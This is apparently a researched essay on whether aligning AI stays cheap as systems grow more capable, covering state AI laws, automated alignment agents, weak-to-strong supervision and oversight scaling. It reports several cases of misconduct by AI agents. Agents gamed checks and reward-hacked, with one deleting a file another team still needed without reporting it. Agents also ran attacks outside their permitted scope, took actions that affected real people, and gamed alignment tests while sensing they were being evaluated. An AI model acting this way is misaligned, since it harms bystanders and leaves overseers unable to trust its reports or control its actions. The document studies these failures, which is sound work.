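A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and models that predict text better have lower perplexity. Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. The two companies agreed that they needed a shared limit but disagreed about how to tell when a developer had broken it. Such a limit is hard to maintain if each side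 can comply with its wording and continue to race.

### Capture and commercial pressure

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. He meant that established companies would shape the rules for their own benefit, for instance by hindering new competitors. In June, he had warned that restricting access to America's best models could undercut the country's strategy for staying ahead, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

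The charge has some basis. Anthropic had circulated a draft bill in Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. The AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin argued that the bill set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a dangerous system, and Mowshowitz wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better. But the November plan would give the government power to stop Anthropic's own training, and the plan's waiting period would mostly affect the companies with the strongest models. A company trying only to protect itself from small competitors would probably have asked for something else.

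Other critics think the companies mean what they say but won't be able to act on it. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI spending will exceed $7 trillion over five years, which developers can recover only by making large profits. Companies about to go public also have to show investors a steady supply of better models. Trump had repeated that he would not slow AI down. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Mills that AI could not be safely scaled and that the top companies should stop using their vast computing power to improve models.

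The record so far supports a moderate version of this view. Commercial pressure didn't prevent short delays, and Anthropic announced one less than two weeks after going public. But Anthropic withdrew its only open-ended promise before it became expensive, and developers have asked for a law before they accept another such promise. Strong evidence against the forecast would be a developer keeping an expensive measure for years while its rivals went without it, and no developer has done that yet.

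### Charging every developer the same cost

A law requiring a safety measure can help even if it doesn't make the measure cheaper. Suppose the measure costs $50 million a year, and a company that adopts it alone also loses $400 million in sales to faster rivals, for a total of $450 million. If the law requires every developer to adopt it, each pays $50 million and none loses customers to a less careful company.

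Three American states have passed laws of this kind. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires frameworks but allows only 72 hours for reporting, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

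The revenue threshold partly answers the charge of regulatory capture, because the smallest companies would pay nothing for an audit. If an audit cost $5 million, it would take 1% of the revenue of a company just above New York's threshold and less than 0.01% of Anthropic's, at its third-quarter rate. A state law also has little effect on a foreign developer that releases open weights and has no staff or assets in America, so it can't make the cost equal for all developers.

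GovAI credits voluntary frameworks like Anthropic's with providing a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, which made such frameworks mandatory for frontier developers in August 2025. This is the best evidence for Amodei's argument that one company can improve the whole industry's behaviour. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices matched the Californian and European requirements.

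So far, though, the state laws mainly make developers share the cost of paperwork, reporting and audits. They require a framework but don't require it to be strict. Less than two months after SB 53 came into force, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Punishing companies for breaking their published promises also gives them a reason to make those promises less ambitious. Calvin accused Anthropic of doing this when it wrote a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Amodei defended that document, too, as necessary for flexibility.

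The penalties are also small. The RAISE Act allows a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A fine of that size may be enough to make a company file a report on time, because filing costs little. It wouldn't persuade a company to delay a model for a month, and no state requires such a delay.

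## Do low costs for assistants tell us the cost for more capable systems?

Low costs for assistants are a good guide to the costs for more capable systems only where people can still tell good work from bad. InstructGPT's labellers could read two summaries and choose the better one, but few of them could have done the same for two vaccine designs. Developers want future models to do work that even specialists struggle to check.

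### Why alignment might stay cheap

The results from assistants give a reason to expect low costs for more capable systems. InstructGPT's assistant training used less than 2% as much computation as GPT-3's pretraining, and in Bai and colleagues' experiments the loss of ability from such training disappeared as models grew. More capable systems will probably also be neural networks that developers pretrain and then train further. If the same methods work on them, alignment should take a similar or smaller share of the budget and pass Christiano's test of a falling share. The cost is low partly because customers want models that follow instructions, but they will presumably want that from later systems too.

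A more capable model may also be easier to align, because it better understands what people mean. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

AI systems could also do much of the alignment work themselves. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that learning to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of difficult work, and that people are too slow and too few to do it quickly. An AI that matched top human experts at alignment research could do the same work much faster. If skilled labour is the main expense, the alignment tax would fall while the problem got harder.

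### Ten failures and 28 researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents can already do some of this work. They chose ten failures that researchers know how to measure, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, and studied them in open-weight models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

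For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and saw the scores before trying again. The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the method.

The researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method covered:

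share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that improves from 40% to 85% closes three quarters of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fraction closed across three to five tests. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is 43%. A method that leaves any test unimproved scores zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by getting a perfect result on one test and ignoring the rest.

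The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

The human ideas came from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven failures. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven failures after an average of 6.4 hours. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

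Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison favored the agents. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, whereas the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck.

Five agents working for two days at about $4 an hour each still cost at most $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour. Neither figure includes graphics processors or the work of choosing and validating the tests.

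The performance tax also seems to have been small. The researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered scores on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. But this check could have missed small losses and losses in abilities it didn't cover.

A second experiment is closer to the case that matters, where a weaker system has to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. The best data set had about 2,400 examples, while Tülu 3, a published training recipe for open-weight models, uses about 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

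However, the stronger model scored only slightly higher on Epoch AI's capability index, at 158 against 156 for Sonnet 5. It had already received some alignment training, and the agent had been optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score. The experiment is good evidence that fixing known failures can take few resources, but weaker evidence about failures nobody has a test for. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvements would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

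### When people can't judge the answers

RLHF teaches a model what people prefer, so it depends on people preferring the better answer. If each rater picks the better of two answers 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five raters is right about 84% of the time. A developer can therefore improve accuracy by paying for more ratings.

Now suppose the worse answer is more flattering, and each rater picks the better one only 40% of the time. A majority of five raters is then right only 32% of the time, so collecting more ratings makes the training signal worse. Harder work made alignment more expensive in the first case, but here it makes the method fail no matter how much we spend on raters.

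In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a version of this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They let a weak model stand in for the human supervisor and trained a stronger model on its answers, including its mistakes. They wanted to know whether the stronger model would copy the mistakes or work out what the supervisor had been trying to teach. Their measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

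PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

The strong ceiling is the score the stronger model gets when it learns from correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap, which is a PGR of 0.5. A PGR of zero means the student did no better than its supervisor.

Students usually did better than their supervisors. GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level on standard language tasks when its supervisor was at about GPT-2's level and the training was adjusted to reinforce GPT-4's own confident answers. But students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, as reward models do in RLHF.

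AI agents have since made a lot of progress on this problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that proposed ideas, ran experiments and outperformed human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that the agents reached a final PGR of 0.97 on a set of chat data after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

That almost completely solves the problem on one data set, at a trivial price for a frontier developer. But the researchers could calculate the PGR only because they had correct answers that they withheld from the student. If nobody can check a system's work, nobody knows how well it could perform, and an agent searching for a better method has no score to improve. A method that works where correct answers are available may also work where they aren't, though a student might learn to imitate human mistakes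 more readily than a small model's.

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability widens. They had models play four games in which one side oversees the other, and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. They estimated that, with a 400-point gap in general ability, oversight would succeed 52% of the time in a debating game and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three. The estimates allowed for intermediate overseers and fell further for stronger systems.

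The estimates come from games and rest on fitted curves, so the exact figures are weak evidence. The difference between the games is more informative. Oversight may stay practical for some kinds of work and fail early for others, in which case no single alignment tax will describe a whole system.

Automated alignment research still requires judgment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the research could go wrong even if the AI agents doing it don't sabotage it. Much alignment research consists of vague tasks with no agreed test of success. Agents could make systematic mistakes in these tasks that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving developers confident in a system they had failed to align. The whole programme might also cost very little, which would be misleading if the system weren't aligned.

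### Agents that find shortcuts

Developers can do without human judges when a computer can check the result, for example by running tests on a program. But reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the check, so an agent may find a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it. The table includes further figures from a Ukrainian news report on the results, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато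 менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These results give some support for optimism. The model that cheated least is also one of the most capable, and OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven models with the lowest cheating rates. Rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so training agents on checkable goals doesn't inevitably lead to heavy cheating. Developers seem able to reduce cheating a great deal while keeping their models competitive.

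Nobody has published what that reduction cost, though. Even a low rate of cheating adds up when agents do many tasks. If each task carried an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, an agent would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. At 4.1%, it would almost certainly cheat at least once. Scenarios built to tempt an agent probably exaggerate the rate in normal use, but falsifying even 0.8% of entries would be unacceptable in bookkeeping.

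A low rate of misbehavior on one test also may not carry over to another. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra misbehaved less than its predecessor in simulated coding tasks. Three weeks after the release, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that, in simulated security tests, Astra attempted attacks outside the permitted scope more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI switched off the model's cybersecurity filters for these tests to see what it would attempt.

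Both results can be correct because the situations were so different. A forum post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* (2026), points out that the two lowest categories of flag in OpenAI's simulation were almost as common as before. It takes this as a sign that OpenAI fixes visible failures one at a time without addressing the underlying problem. That is plausible, but the pattern could also arise because the most serious misbehaviour is the easiest for a model to recognise and avoid.

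Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 with access to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. It did so even though Anthropic had used the usual methods and given it extensive alignment training.

Better test results may mean that a model has stopped misbehaving, or only that it has learned what the tests check for. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control, and that good results on alignment tests may reflect training that taught models to game them. According to Transformer, the testing group Apollo Research found its tests of Astra less informative because the model so often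 mentioned that it might be under evaluation.

### Choosing what to research

The agents in Chen and colleagues' study worked towards scores that people had defined for them. Someone still has to decide which problems to work on and which proposals to try. A poor choice can waste months, even if each experiment is cheap.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can make such choices. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments, and models try to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human expert.

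A score of 60% on only 92 pairs is barely better than guessing. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 55 right about 4% of the time, and the chance that at least one of several coin-tossers would do so is higher.

There are two reasons not to read too much into this. First, agreeing with experts isn't the same as being right. The benchmark uses human preferences because no better answer was available, so a model with better judgment than the experts would lose marks for disagreeing with them. Second, a reader in the discussion of *TASTE* (2026) calculated that the people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought the models hadn't used enough computation either. Both might score higher in a more careful test.

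Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods. If a researcher spent just ten minutes reviewing each one, the review would take about 267 hours and cost $40,000 at the study's rate, far more than it cost to run the agents for any one of the failures. If AI makes experiments almost free, checking proposals and choosing among them could become the main expense of alignment.

The agents' work is hard to check for other reasons too. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) describes three projects at Arcadia Impact where each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code and jargon-heavy text. Researchers who read this output often formed wrong impressions. The agents sometimes cheated openly to raise a score, and sometimes pursued a score that missed the point of the task.

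Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the results the researchers reported came from cheating. But they warned that these agents made little effort to avoid detection, and that an agent that made more effort might be much harder to catch.

### Low risk from limited ability

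Today's AI systems may cause little harm because they are well aligned or because they aren't capable enough to cause much, so their safety record is ambiguous evidence of alignment. Similarly, a year without theft is weak evidence of an employee's honesty if the employee had no access to the accounts.

In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the claim as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that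 its methods would detect a higher risk.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues had less access to information than Anthropic later announced for independent evaluators.

If they are right, the low cost of aligning current models is partly due to those models being unable to do much damage even if they were misaligned. That reassurance weakens as models improve. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have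 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

It is also becoming harder to show that a model's abilities are limited. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A smooth cost trend across past models would not predict such a change.

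### Three claims about later costs

People who say that alignment will or won't stay cheap may mean any of three things. The first is that current methods will keep working at a low cost. The second is that these methods will stop working, so their cost won't matter. The third is that developers will need new methods, whose cost nobody knows yet. The second and third claims are compatible, but the third adds that a replacement exists, and it could be cheap.

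| Claim | Alignment's share of resources | Failures in work that is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Current methods stay cheap | Flat or falling | Stay rare as models improve |
| Current methods stop working | Also flat or falling | Become more common, even with more feedback |
| New methods are needed | Depends on the new methods | Fall only after developers adopt them |

The first two claims predict the same costs, so researchers can't distinguish between them by measuring cost unless they also measure whether the method still works.

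One way to do this is to have people judge work before they can check it, then compare their judgments with the correct answers. For example, people could judge forecasts before the outcomes are known, or proofs before a computer checks them. If raters approved 3% of wrong answers from one generation of models and 9% from the next, on tasks of similar difficulty, that would favour the second claim. The tasks must be similarly difficult because people give newer models harder work, which would raise the error rate even if alignment hadn't changed.

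Weak-to-strong experiments can provide another measurement if researchers gradually widen the capability gap between supervisor and student. If the first claim is right, the share of the performance gap recovered should stay high, including on tasks that weren't used to develop the method. A steady fall would be evidence for the second claim. Researchers could also leave some kinds of failure out of training and test for them only at the end. If training removes only the failures it targets, it will leave in place any that developers haven't thought of.

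The cost of new methods is easier to judge if developers report how much they must spend to reach a fixed level of reliability. Suppose a developer spends 2% of a model's budget on alignment, and the model fails seriously on one task in 1,000. With the same 2%, the next model fails seriously on five tasks in 1,000, and reducing that to one would take 10% of its budget. If the developer kept spending 2%, its accounts would show no increase in alignment's share of the budget, even though the share needed for the same reliability had risen fivefold.

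The computation needed for some possible additions has already been estimated. For example, OpenAI's monitoring of reinforcement learning needs about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. Keeping a model's reasoning readable may also make the model less capable or require more computation.

Measuring reliability will itself become more expensive. To be 95% confident that a failure happens in fewer than a fraction *p* of tasks, testers need to see about 3/*p* tasks in a row without one:

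(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 / p

Testing for a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tasks. At ten cents for a short question, the test costs $3,000. At $100 for a task that takes an agent a day, it costs $3 million, and a developer would have to repeat it for each version it wanted to compare. Similarly, Chen and colleagues expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability because the harder failures may appear only in long tasks, which give researchers much less feedback.

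Developers can't safely put off these measurements until they depend on the systems. Christiano told the podcast host Daniel Filan that it may be hard to take work back from AI because people might have no other efficient way to get it done, and because by the time they noticed a problem, the systems might be able to stop them.
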